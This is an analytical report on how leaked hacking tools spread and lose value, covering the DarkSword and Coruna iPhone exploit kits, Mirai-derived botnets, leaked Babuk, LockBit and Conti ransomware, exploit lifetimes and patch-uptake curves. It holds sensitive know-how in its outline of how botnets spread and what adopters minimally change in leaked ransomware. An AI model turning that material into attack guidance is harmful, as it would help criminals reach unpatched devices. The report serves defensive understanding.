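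The buyer was Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that says it resells exploits to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Williams contacted the firm in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first contract was worth about $240,000, and one from December 2023 was worth $2 million. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, of which he received at least $1.3 million. He estimated that the loss of two of the tools had cost Trenchant $35 million.

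Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had a component of one of its products. The company started an inquiry, which found no break-in, and had Williams supervise the person running it. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee. The company then fired that employee, apparently on suspicion of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, and he later said he was a scapegoat. Williams signed his last contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating. He confessed in August after agents showed him their evidence.

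US officials say that Operation Zero resold some of the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. According to Zero Day, Williams found that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold, but he kept selling. On the day Williams was sentenced in February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and several associates, including a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. This connects Operation Zero with organised crime, although it doesn't show that the gang received any of Trenchant's exploits.

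One possible explanation is that Trenchant wrote Coruna, Williams sold it to a Russian broker, a Russian espionage group used it in Ukraine, and criminals in China got it afterwards. The dates are compatible with this theory. Williams was selling exploits from 2022 to 2025, and his $2 million contract dates from the same month as the newest iOS version that Coruna can attack.

But the court records don't identify the tools, and the judge closed the part of the sentencing hearing that dealt with the harm done, so the theory that Williams sold Coruna may never be confirmed. Williams admitted to eight components, while Coruna has 23 exploits, although one component might contain several. The first known user was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian agency, so the theory also requires an additional sale or a second leak. Google, which has followed the kit for longest, calls the route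 unclear. The theft from Trenchant is proved, a link between Coruna and Trenchant is likely, and it is a reasonable guess that Williams sold Coruna.

### A second-hand market

Google Threat Intelligence Group sees Coruna's path as a sign of an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. iVerify estimates that about half a dozen toolkits for taking over iPhones circulate on that market at any time. Its brief gives no source for the number, and the toolkits are hard for outsiders to count because the market's participants avoid publicity.

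The contracts that Williams signed show how Operation Zero paid for exploits. It made a first payment after confirming that an exploit worked, then further payments for as long as it kept working. In one case, he agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. A patch can therefore suddenly end a seller's income. A broker who expects a patch has good reason to resell the exploit quickly, and after the patch to offer it cheaply to buyers who don't mind that it fails on updated phones. No published document shows that this happened with Coruna, but such resales would produce the same sequence of users, from careful to careless.

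Campaigners and some security analysts disagree about the firms that make such tools. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, blames a lack of effective regulation and says exploits will get out without it. Responding to similar criticism, Uren says governments need private suppliers because many agencies are too small to write their own exploits and the NSA won't share its best ones. He expects stricter checks on staff instead. Trenchant sold only to the kind of customers a regulator would approve, so limits on sales would not have stopped Williams. Moving the work back inside government would not reliably prevent leaks either, since EternalBlue leaked from the NSA.

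### DarkSword's private users

Google published its findings on a second kit on 18 March 2026, two weeks after its report on Coruna. DarkSword uses six vulnerabilities and attacks a much narrower range of phones, those with iOS 18.4 to 18.7. It was also much fresher. Attackers had exploited three of the six flaws as zero-days, and Apple finished patching all six only with iOS 26.3. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) identifies these users:

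| First seen | User | Targets | Final payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | UNC6748, an unidentified group | People in Saudi Arabia, through a site that imitated Snapchat | GHOSTKNIFE, which takes messages and can record sound |
| Late November 2025 | Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor | People in Turkey and, from January 2026, Malaysia | GHOSTSABER, which copies files and runs further commands |
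| December 2025 | UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites | GHOSTBLADE, which copies a wide range of data once and stops |

All of DarkSword's users loaded the exploits with nearly the same program and changed mainly what surrounded it. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim and added checks on the device. UNC6748 made its pages harder to analyse. UNC6353 apparently changed the least. A comment in Russian suggests that its programmers didn't know whether one inherited step was still necessary, and their copy didn't support iOS 18.7, though the other users' copies already did. Google thinks that DarkSword's own developers wrote GHOSTBLADE, which UNC6353 used, so the group may have used the kit almost as it arrived.

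Nobody has publicly identified those developers. iVerify (2026) notes that the kit's instructions and variable names are in English while the comments on the Ukrainian attack server are in Russian, which suggests one party built it and another ran it. The Russian group left the full code on its server, readable and unprotected. iVerify found it through a suspicious address on the same infrastructure the group had used for Coruna.

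### The public copy

On 23 March 2026, five days after the reports, the technology site iClarified wrote in *Hackers Leak 'DarkSword' iPhone Exploit Used in Real Attacks* (2026) that DarkSword was on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It is unknown who put it there. Greg Lesnewisch, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told The Hacker News (2026) that the copy came directly from one of the hacked websites UNC6353 had used.

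If he is right, this leak happened without a thief inside the developer's office or a disloyal manager. A website that delivers exploits has to send them to visitors' phones, and a visitor who knows what to look for can save them. Buckeye probably got its NSA tools in a similar way, by recording an attack. Careful operators reduce the risk by encrypting the exploits and filtering visitors, as PARS Defense did, but when a kit has many users, one careless user can expose it.

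Security companies may add to the risk when they publish the addresses of attack sites. Kaspersky collected every component of Coruna because some of the addresses in Google's report were still live, and people with worse intentions could have done the same. In DarkSword's case, iVerify says it worked with Ukraine's national response team to deal with the threat before publication. No public evidence shows whether the person who posted DarkSword's code needed help from the reports.

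The first known use after the posting came three days later, on 26 March. A group that Proofpoint calls TA446 and links to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) sent emails posing as invitations to a discussion at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The recipients included Leonid Volkov, a prominent Russian opposition politician. Other targets worked in government, universities, finance and law, a much wider range than usual for this group. Proofpoint had never before seen it go after Apple devices.

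Proofpoint has good but incomplete evidence that TA446 used DarkSword. A copy of the kit's loader uploaded to VirusTotal referred to a domain that TA446 controlled, and a scan of that domain showed it serving the first parts of the kit, including the browser exploit. But when Proofpoint's automated system followed a link in one of the emails, it received a harmless PDF, probably because the server sent only iPhones to the exploits. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian APT Star Blizzard Adopts DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit*, Proofpoint didn't observe the exploits being delivered to a victim. Whether TA446 infected anyone is unknown. Proofpoint also found no sign of the exploits that break out of the browser's sandbox, and without those the attack can't take over the phone.

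Lesnewisch said that TA446 was using the same version as UNC6353 and had probably taken it from the leak. The two Russian groups might instead have shared the code directly, which would also explain the matching version. The timing makes the leak the better explanation, since TA446 had shown no interest in iPhones until the week the code appeared on GitHub.

Several experts expected amateurs to use the leaked code too. Cole assumed people were already using it all over the world, and Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought large-scale use very likely, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword's GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. These were expectations from the first days after the leak, not accounts of attacks they had seen.

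A month later, *Three lessons from DarkSword* (Pazukhin and Avraham, 2026), a study for the device management company Jamf, examined the leaked code. It was a development version full of readable debugging messages, which would help a newcomer understand it. But it worked less than half the time in the study's tests, while buyers of professional spyware expect over 90%. The code also has to account for 156 combinations of phone model and iOS version, each with its own memory layout. Someone who downloads it gets that work already done, but must redo much of it to support new phones and iOS versions.

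Pazukhin and Avraham also conclude that DarkSword was made for stealing cryptocurrency, because the leaked copy looks for wallet apps. That seems too strong, because GHOSTBLADE also collects messages, call records, location history, health data and Wi-Fi passwords. It takes so much that its targets are weak evidence of what its user wanted. iVerify considers it a spying tool that incidentally checks for wallets.

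### Apple's response

Apple had patched the flaws in both kits before the public heard of either, so its main problem was getting people to install the updates. Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk* (2026) reports that Apple released emergency updates for iOS 15 and 16, for older phones, on 11 March 2026. Cole connected this unusual step with Coruna, and said the fear was that someone might turn the kit into a worm that spread by text message. After the DarkSword leak, Apple began showing lock-screen warnings on phones with outdated software. The US government added DarkSword's flaws to the list that federal agencies must patch.

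iVerify estimated that up to 270 million devices were running versions that DarkSword could attack. This is a count of phones at risk, not of victims. Up to a quarter of all iPhones still had some version of iOS 18, partly, Cole thought, because their owners disliked the new design or the AI features of iOS 26. He told CyberScoop that Apple had not made security updates for iOS 18 like the ones it had made for older versions. Google Threat Intelligence Group, however, lists iOS 18 fixes for five of the six flaws, the last of them in version 18.7.3. Since the attack fails if any necessary link in the chain is missing, a phone with that version was probably safe. An Apple spokesperson told TechCrunch that the latest versions of iOS 15 through iOS 26 were all protected, according to iHeart's *Millions of iPhone Users Vulnerable After Hacking Tool Posted Online* (2026).

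### How fast each kit spread

Coruna took roughly ten months to go from its first known user to its third. A new group was apparently using DarkSword within three days of its appearance on GitHub. Similarly, someone used the Shadow Brokers' Windows tools within four days. Public posting seems to spread tools far faster than private resale, and it is free for the recipient.

The gap is uncertain because Coruna's dates only record when Google first saw each user, and the sales may have come much earlier. DarkSword reached three sets of users in about two months while it was still private. Its developers or a broker may have been selling it to several customers at once as a current product, rather than passing on an old kit. A kit can take weeks or many months to spread privately, depending on who is selling it and how long they expect the exploits to keep working.

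iPhone users also had less protection from DarkSword before its code leaked. When Google first saw the kit in use, in November 2025, Apple had not yet fixed three of its six flaws, and within weeks the kit could attack iOS 18.7, which had come out only that September. By the time the code was public, Apple had fixed all six flaws, so the kit could not attack updated iPhones. The quick adopter in March was also an experienced state group that already had its own servers, hacked email accounts and a list of targets, so it needed only the exploits, which the leak supplied.

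## How leaked malware source code becomes new malware

Patches stopped both iPhone kits on updated phones, but malware is harder to stop when its source code has leaked, because people who have the code can keep changing it. If a manufacturer fixes the flaw the malware exploits, a programmer can add an exploit for another. Programmers can also adapt the malware to a new kind of device or combine parts of it with other code. Someone who has only the finished program can make some of these changes too, but the work is slow and error-prone.

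Source code can stay useful long after the flaws it first relied on are gone. The best-documented example is Mirai, whose code appeared online in autumn 2016 and was still turning up in new malware in August 2026. Mirai's makers posted the code deliberately, so it was a release rather than a leak, but people who downloaded it could use it just as they would leaked code.

### Mirai and the attack on Dyn

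Mirai takes over cheap internet-connected devices, such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. It joins them into a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Operators use it mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send a server so much traffic that real visitors can't get through.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traces Mirai's spread from August 2016 to February 2017. The researchers monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for its probes, set up decoy devices and collected logs from victims. Each infected device contacted random addresses and, when something answered, tried ten logins from a list of 62 common factory usernames and passwords. If one worked, a separate server installed Mirai on the new device, which then began contacting random addresses too. Mirai infected nearly 65,000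 devices in its first 20 hours, and the number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

*Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Mirai botnet was created by Paras Jha and Josiah White, who ran a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks. In September 2016 it sent 1.1 terabits per second of traffic at the hosting company OVH from 145,000 devices. It also knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for about four days.

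On 30 September 2016, a user called Anna-Senpai posted Mirai's source code on the online forum Hackforums. The next day, KrebsOnSecurity (2016) wrote that the release virtually guaranteed a flood of attacks from new botnets. On 21 October, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other large sites became hard to reach.

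The botnet that attacked Dyn was apparently not the original Mirai botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues extracted the names of control servers from captured copies of Mirai and traced which servers shared internet addresses. They found 33 clusters that shared no addresses with each other. The cluster behind the Dyn attack became the largest, as measured roughly by how often infected devices looked up its servers, even though its programs showed no sign of development. Another cluster rapidly added new passwords but ranked only 19th. The published code already worked, so in those first months an operator could succeed by running it largely unchanged.

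One person can run several botnets, so the 33 clusters may represent fewer than 33 adopters. Variant names are even less reliable for counting adopters. The security firm Fortinet, quoted by SecurityWeek, concluded that a single author had made the variants Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni. Still, some operators were clearly rivals. Mirai removes competing malware, including other versions of itself, from the devices it infects, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses that issued attacks were also targets of Mirai attacks.

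The most effective early change was to exploit a flaw in the remote-management system of home routers, which some variants began doing in late November 2016. The number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000, and customers of Deutsche Telekom lost their connections. The company soon patched its routers, and by the end of February 2017 the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000.

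### How the variants grew apart

Later variants relied less on passwords and more on exploits. Famera and colleagues compared Mirai with four of them:

| Variant | Year of discovery | Estimated devices | Known flaws used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 2016 | 493,000 | 0 |
| Satori | 2017 | 280,000 | 3 |
| Moobot | 2019 | 18,705 | 6 |
| Mukashi | 2020 | Unknown | 1 |
| Sonic (an unofficial name) | 2021 | Unknown | 7, plus 3 unidentified |

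All four variants kept Mirai's basic way of searching for devices and spreading. They differed in the equipment they attacked, which ranged from Zyxel storage drives to video-conferencing systems. In 2021, more than three years after its first outbreak, Satori came back with an exploit for roadside units that measure traffic by detecting drivers' phones.

Botnets that used more exploits did not reliably infect more devices. Satori infected 280,000 devices within twelve hours through flaws in widely sold routers, while the estimate for Moobot is under 19,000. These estimates come from different observers using different methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The Satori figure is also an early count, and Famera and colleagues put its later peak at almost 700,000.

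In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) used the same method to track two botnets, Hajime and Mozi, from July 2022 to February 2023. They describe both as building on Mirai's password-guessing code. Mirai's operators sent commands from central servers, which police can seize, but Hajime and Mozi pass commands between infected devices over a public file-sharing network. The team's programs joined that network, posed as infected devices, and repeatedly queried the real ones for other infected devices.

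On an average day, Hajime had about 14,300 devices and Mozi about 17,100. Hajime used 10 entry points and Mozi 15, but they shared only four, including password guessing. Less than 1% of their internet addresses overlapped on any day. Over eight months, Böck and colleagues found only 611 cases in which one botnet might have taken a device from the other. They suspect that the operators deliberately chose different flaws to avoid competing. An earlier study had found Mirai variants competing for the same devices.

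The Hajime botnet reached 182 countries, while 93% of the Mozi botnet's infections were in China, India, Russia and Greece. Ten internet providers could have removed about four-fifths of Mozi by cutting off their infected customers.

Nobody seemed to be improving the Hajime and Mozi botnets. Hajime had received no update since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in June 2021. Yet Mozi lost only about one device a day on average, and Hajime about twelve, because new vulnerable devices kept coming online and the botnets found them automatically. So a variant can persist without its makers, as WannaCry has.

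### Tracing descent

Researchers rarely have the source code of a new variant, so they infer its ancestry from the finished program. In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) did this for 103,883 samples from 538 families, using methods that biologists use to work out how species are related. They ran each sample in an isolated environment, recorded its structure, its behaviour and an image of its memory, and reduced the record to a list of 1,000 numbers. The distance between two lists represents how far the programs have diverged. An algorithm called neighbour-joining builds a tree from these distances, joining one pair at a time and choosing each pair to keep the total branch length small.

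Amalan and colleagues tested the tree on pairs of samples that shared an immediate parent. In each pair, the sample on the shorter branch should be older. They compared this prediction with the date each sample first appeared on VirusTotal, and the order matched for 87.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The test is imperfect because a program can be submitted long after it was written, but a result that far above chance is good evidence that the tree reflects real history.

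Function names left in the programs also show how people reused Mirai. Mirai has 37 named functions for attacking targets, finding devices and removing rivals. Moobot contains 14 of them, including all the attack functions, along with new attacks built on top. This suggests its author copied the whole program and extended it. Bashlite, another botnet program, shares only the code for finding devices and removing rivals, which suggests someone copied just that part from one program to the other.

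The tree is less reliable about which family came first. It shows Bashlite and Gafgyt as separate descendants of Mirai, but Antonakakis and colleagues treat them as two names for one family that predates Mirai. Amalan and colleagues themselves note that Mirai's developers borrowed from Bashlite. The tree also links Mirai to the ransomware Conti and the spying tool Turla, but Amalan and colleagues found no other evidence for these links. Because the method connects every family to some other, a weak link may not reflect a real relationship.

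### Mirai's descendants in 2025 and 2026

Aisuru, the largest DDoS botnet of 2025, was built on Mirai's code, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). ThaiCERT's *Botnet “Aisuru” Launches Record-Breaking 20 Tbps DDoS Attacks Using Global IoT Devices* (2025) also traces Aisuru to Mirai, citing the network security firm Netscout. Aisuru's attacks grew quickly. In *Aisuru botnet*, Cloudflare, which shields websites from such attacks, describes one it blocked in October 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports a larger attack in November, which lasted 35 seconds.

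| Date | Botnet | Peak traffic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Mirai | 1.1 Tbps | Famera and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Aisuru | 6.35 Tbps, then over 11 Tbps | KrebsOnSecurity |
| 6 October 2025 | Aisuru | 29.6 Tbps | KrebsOnSecurity |
| 31 October 2025 | Aisuru | 29.7 Tbps | Cloudflare |
| November 2025 | Aisuru/Kimwolf | 31.4 Tbps | The Hacker News |

Most of this growth probably has little to do with the code. KrebsOnSecurity put Aisuru at about 300,000 devices in October 2025, roughly twice as many as Mirai used against OVH, but Aisuru's traffic was 27 times as heavy. Each device therefore sent about 99 megabits per second, compared with about 8 for Mirai in 2016. Mirai's devices were mostly in South America and Southeast Asia, often on slow connections, while Aisuru drew most of its traffic from customers of American providers such as AT&T and Comcast. The calculation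 is rough because Aisuru's owners may have used several botnets at once, but it suggests that a leaked program can become more dangerous simply because the devices it infects have better connections.

Aisuru's operators also made real improvements. In October 2025 they used Aisuru to start Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices behind the protection of a home network. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that several other botnets copied this method after the security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw it exploited in January 2026. By then, the original code was nearly ten years old.

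In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Such counts are uncertain. Akamai, an internet company that helped with the operation, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf alone had infected one to four million.

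The largest attacks then became rarer. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above 1 Tbps between July and September, down from 805 in the previous quarter, and thought the police action might be the reason. But Mirai-type traffic continued. In August alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of it, about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

New Mirai variants had also appeared, including Evooo1Bot, which had been active since July according to ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a Japanese version of a Fortinet report. Evooo1Bot reuses Mirai's DDoS code but adds encrypted communication, a tool for stealing passwords, and exploits for ten flaws, the oldest catalogued in 2007. It also turns its victims' devices into proxies, according to Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026).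 A proxy passes on other people's traffic and hides where it comes from, so the operator can sell this service as well as attacks.

### Babuk and the VMware servers

Babuk was a ransomware gang that shut down in 2021, soon after attacking the police department of Washington, D.C. Its builder, a program that generates custom copies of the ransomware, leaked that June, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators*. The ransomware's source code leaked in September and included a version for ESXi, a VMware product that lets one physical server run many virtual computers. A criminal who locks the files on such a server can disable all its virtual computers at once.

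*Hypervisor Ransomware*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, found little reuse of the leaked Babuk code through early 2022 apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and an occasional Windows program. Then ten families of ESXi ransomware based on Babuk emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023. An earlier case, Cheerscrypt, came to light in May 2022, about eight months after the leak. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targeting ESXi Devices* reports that it had hit several servers.

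SentinelLABS looked for malware derived from Babuk's leaked source code by first searching for an ungrammatical status message that two programmers would be unlikely to write independently. Its researchers also built their own copy of Babuk from the leaked files, keeping the function names that criminals usually remove. They then compared how this copy and each suspected derivative searched for files, read instructions and encrypted data.

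In February 2023, ransomware called ESXiArgs hit more than 3,800 organisations, and some reports attributed it to Babuk's code. SentinelLABS compared the two programs and found that they shared only a freely available encryption component, while their main functions were entirely different. Anyone can use a public component, so sharing one is very weak evidence that one program was derived from the other.

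Even a close match doesn't prove that someone used the public leak. One sample linked to the REvil gang resembled both Babuk and an early Conti program, but REvil had been using ESXi ransomware since June 2021, before Babuk's source code leaked. SentinelLABS suggests that the three gangs may have hired the same developer, shared code or suffered smaller private leaks. The ten families therefore may not all have adopted the leaked code independently.

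The delay was most likely due to a lack of early demand. Criminals already had plenty of Windows ransomware, so Babuk's Windows version offered them little. Few knew how to write ransomware for Linux-type systems such as ESXi, but smaller groups had a reason to want Babuk's code only as ESXi servers became popular targets. Large gangs including LockBit and Conti began attacking these servers during 2021 and 2022. Joseph Carson of the security firm Delinea told The Record that newly disclosed VMware flaws may have added to the interest.

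The delay may have been shorter than it appears, since SentinelLABS notes that researchers pay much more attention to Windows, so early Linux variants could have gone unseen. Babuk was also harder to use than Mirai, because its users first had to break into a company's network, while Mirai found victims automatically.

### A code base, a generator and a manual

The Babuk leak contained both source code and a builder. Three other leaks show more clearly what each kind of material offers.

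The source code of Zeus, a program that stole bank logins from Windows computers, leaked in 2011. Other criminals soon used it to build and sell competing products, such as Ice IX and Citadel, without having to start from scratch. Most of the thieves who eventually benefited from the leak never worked with the source code, because they bought finished products.

The builder for LockBit's ransomware leaked in September 2022. The user enters settings, such as the text of the ransom note, and the builder generates a finished program for locking files and another for unlocking them. A gang called Bl00dy was using it within about a week. The first new ESXi ransomware families took far longer to appear after Babuk's source code leaked.

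In August 2021, a disgruntled partner of the Conti gang posted its manuals, which explained in Russian how to get from a first foothold to control of a company's network. Further leaks in 2022 exposed Conti's source code and internal chats. According to SentinelLABS, leaked chats showed that even this large gang, with middle managers and a human resources department, had trouble getting its ESXi ransomware to work. Conti may have solved the problem with Babuk's code, since Conti's ESXi program appeared in April 2022 and resembles Babuk's.

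Reuse of leaked ransomware has become routine. Allan Liska of the intelligence firm Recorded Future, which owns The Record, said his company identified 88 "new" ransomware variants in the first four months of 2023. Most were recycled code from Babuk, Conti, REvil, LockBit and others. He also counted more than 150 "new" groups in 2022, most of them using stolen Conti or REvil code. The Record doesn't explain how he distinguished groups or variants, so the totals are less informative than his finding that most of the programs reused existing code.

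### What adopters change, and who benefits most

The smallest useful change to leaked ransomware is a new key and a new ransom note. Whoever holds the private key can unlock the victim's files, and the note contains the payment instructions, so if both stayed the same, someone else would collect the ransom and control the decryption. A new name takes almost no effort and helps a group look established. For a botnet, the smallest useful change is a new control server, often with a few extra passwords.

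Adding new targets or entry points to leaked code takes more skill. Okiru's author rebuilt Mirai for a type of processor that no earlier variant could infect, and Mukashi's author added an exploit for one company's storage drives. People who reuse leaked code can also change how the program works. Cheerscrypt, which derives from Babuk, renames files before encrypting them instead of afterwards.

The available evidence suggests that most adopters changed the leaked code little, though nobody has published a count. Of the five Babuk relatives that SentinelLABS compared in detail, three stayed close to the original. The program known as Babuk 2023 has a longer list of file types to lock. Play's version has the gang's own file extension and email address, but one sample still had the builder's default file name. Mario's most distinctive feature is a long ransom note with very explicit instructions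 for the victim. The other two, linked to Conti and REvil, use a different encryption method and add features of their own. SentinelLABS concluded that groups with fewer resources were less likely to make significant changes.

Close copies make attribution even harder, but a defence against the original may work against the copies too. Researchers also used the leaked Babuk material to make a free decryption tool.

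Generators probably help unskilled users most. Source code is useful only to someone who can build a working program from it, and readers of a manual still have to carry out the attack themselves. A generator does the programming, so its user only has to choose the settings. One gang's quick adoption of LockBit's builder fits this view, but it is weak evidence. Mirai comes close to a generator because its published code could run with few changes and found its own victims. The user of a ransomware builder still has to get into a company's network, which Conti's manuals helped with. A beginner with both the builder and the manuals would have most of what an attack requires, but would still need practice and a victim.

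## What makes a leaked tool lose its value

A leaked tool is limited by its users' lack of skill, but it also loses value as software makers patch the flaws it uses, security companies update their products to detect it, police arrest the people who run it, and attackers move on to something better.

Patches work against leaked exploits but not against leaked source code. Detection works against both, at least until someone changes the code. Arrests and lack of skill stop individual people from using a tool, but the next person to download it still gets a complete copy. Better tools give attackers less reason to use the old ones but don't disable them.

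### How long a flaw stays secret

A software maker can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, and it may not find out for years. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the group discovered it. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and less than 1% in a typical 90 days.

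These figures support the case for governments keeping flaws secret, since a rival seems unlikely to find the same flaw soon. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, 12.7% were reported by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

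Herr and colleagues gave higher rediscovery rates in the first version of their paper. They also suggested that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the NSA was keeping secret and other people had rediscovered. In the revised version, they dropped that estimate and removed duplicate Chrome reports that came from a single person or from Google's automated testing.

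The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared one private collection with what became public, while Herr and colleagues counted pairs of people who reported the same flaw to its maker. People who report flaws often use similar automated tools, so they tend to find the same ones. Private exploit developers may use other methods and look for other kinds of flaw. Herr and colleagues accept that the data differ but still consider Ablon and Bogart's rates too low, and they object that outsiders can't check such a small, secret dataset. Their own count misses anyone who finds a flaw and tells nobody.

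The gap between the studies may also be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% is a median of yearly figures that varied widely. If the risk of discovery were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean about 13% of exploits became public each year, close to the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*. For leaks from intelligence agencies, the private collection is probably the better guide, since it resembles what those agencies keep.

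Smeets takes a different view in an earlier article, *A Matter of Time* (2018), arguing that cyberweapons lose their power to do harm much sooner than other weapons. How soon depends on the flaw, the access it needs and the payload, as well as the attacker and the defender. Ablon and Bogart tested several of the technical features, including the type of flaw and the platform, and found none that clearly predicted a long or short life. But few of the exploits they studied had become public, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

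The long exploit lifetimes reported in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* are consistent with Smeets's argument, because an exploit can stay secret for years in a private collection, but each use gives defenders a chance to notice it. Publishing an exploit reveals it to everyone, and how long it stays useful then depends on how quickly the software's maker writes a patch and how quickly users install it.

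### How fast patches reach machines

A simple formula shows roughly how many machines stay vulnerable after a patch comes out:

E(t) = E0 [(1 − f) · 2^(−t/h) + f]

E0 is the number of vulnerable machines on the day of the patch, and E(t) is the number still vulnerable t days later. The share of machines that never get the patch is f. The half-life, h, is the number of days it takes half of the other machines to get it.

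Suppose that a flaw affects 1,000,000 machines, that 10% of them never get the patch, and that the number of others still unpatched halves every 60 days. An attacker with the exploit could then reach about 969,000 machines on day 3, 751,000 on day 28 and 113,000 on day 365.

Real patching data provide a test of this curve's shape. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) covers 527 million cases from 2025, each one flaw on one machine. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists all of these flaws as known to have been exploited. Qualys counts days from when CISA listed each flaw, by which time owners had already fixed about one case in seven. The table compares the percentage of cases still open with the illustration and with a version of the formula adjusted to match Qualys' figures on days 28 and 364.

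| Day | Illustration (h = 60, f = 10%) | Adjusted (h = 15.5, f = 9%) | Qualys, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 76% | 68% |
| 28 | 75% | 35% | 35% |
| 91 | 41% | 11% | 21% |
| 182 | 21% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 11% | 9% | 9% |

Flaws on these machines were closed much faster than in the illustration. The adjusted version is closer, but its pace is still too slow in the first week and too fast after that, with 11% of flaws open on day 91 when the real figure was 21%. Qualys reports that 12% of critical flaws were still open after 90 days, so the size of the error depends on which flaws are counted.

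A single half-life fits badly because some kinds of machine get patches much faster than others. Cyentia Institute's *Patching, Fast and Slow* gives a half-life of 36 days for flaws in Microsoft systems and 369 days for those in network devices. The data are several years old, but the reason for the difference still applies: many computers install updates automatically, while other equipment needs someone to test the update and schedule its installation. Adding a fast curve to a slow one would give a steeper start and a longer tail than a single half-life does, as in Qualys' data.

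The data better support the idea that some machines never get the patch. In 2025 the share still open fell only from 9.7% on day 280 to 9.0% on day 364. A remainder like this helps explain how attackers using EternalBlue could keep finding victims for years. But f varies, as the share open after a year was 18% in Qualys' 2022 data and 5% in its 2024 data.

Patching was slower in 2025 than in 2024 at every point Qualys measured. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes this to the increased workload. The median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days, but the number of cases rose by 78%. Abbasi works for Qualys and recommends automated patching, which the company sells. Qualys's customers pay to have their machines scanned for flaws, so patching is probably slower on home routers and cameras, which nobody scans.

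Estimates of the half-life for ordinary flaws vary even more. In Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019), 12 example firms fixed half of their flaws within 90 days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives a figure of 159 days, based on data from all of the more than 500 firms in the same study. A half-life of 60 days is therefore too long for flaws that attackers are known to use, and perhaps too short for the rest.

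### What defenders gain from a leak

The security firm FireEye announced on 8 December 2020 that intruders had stolen the tools its staff used to test clients' defences. None of the tools contained a zero-day exploit. The same day, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that help security products recognise the tools, and a list of 16 known flaws to patch. FireEye had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools, and nobody has since publicly traced a major attack to them.

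The countermeasures probably explain only part of this. The thieves never posted the tools, so criminals could not pick them up. The US government later attributed the wider spying campaign behind the theft to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had good tools of its own and may not have needed FireEye's. Still, FireEye's quick warning did the company little harm and made anyone who used the tools more likely to be caught. The NSA never published anything similar about the tools it had lost.

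Defenders can gain more when the attackers' own software leaks. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* reports that a free Babuk decryption tool came out about two months after the source code leaked. The antivirus company Avast made the tool using keys that had leaked along with the code, and some of the gang's past victims could then recover their files without paying.

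The free tool didn't break Babuk's encryption, so it was no use against adopters who generated their own keys. But the operator of a variant called Tortilla used the same key for every victim. After Dutch police arrested a suspect, Avast and Cisco were able to add that key to the tool in January 2024.

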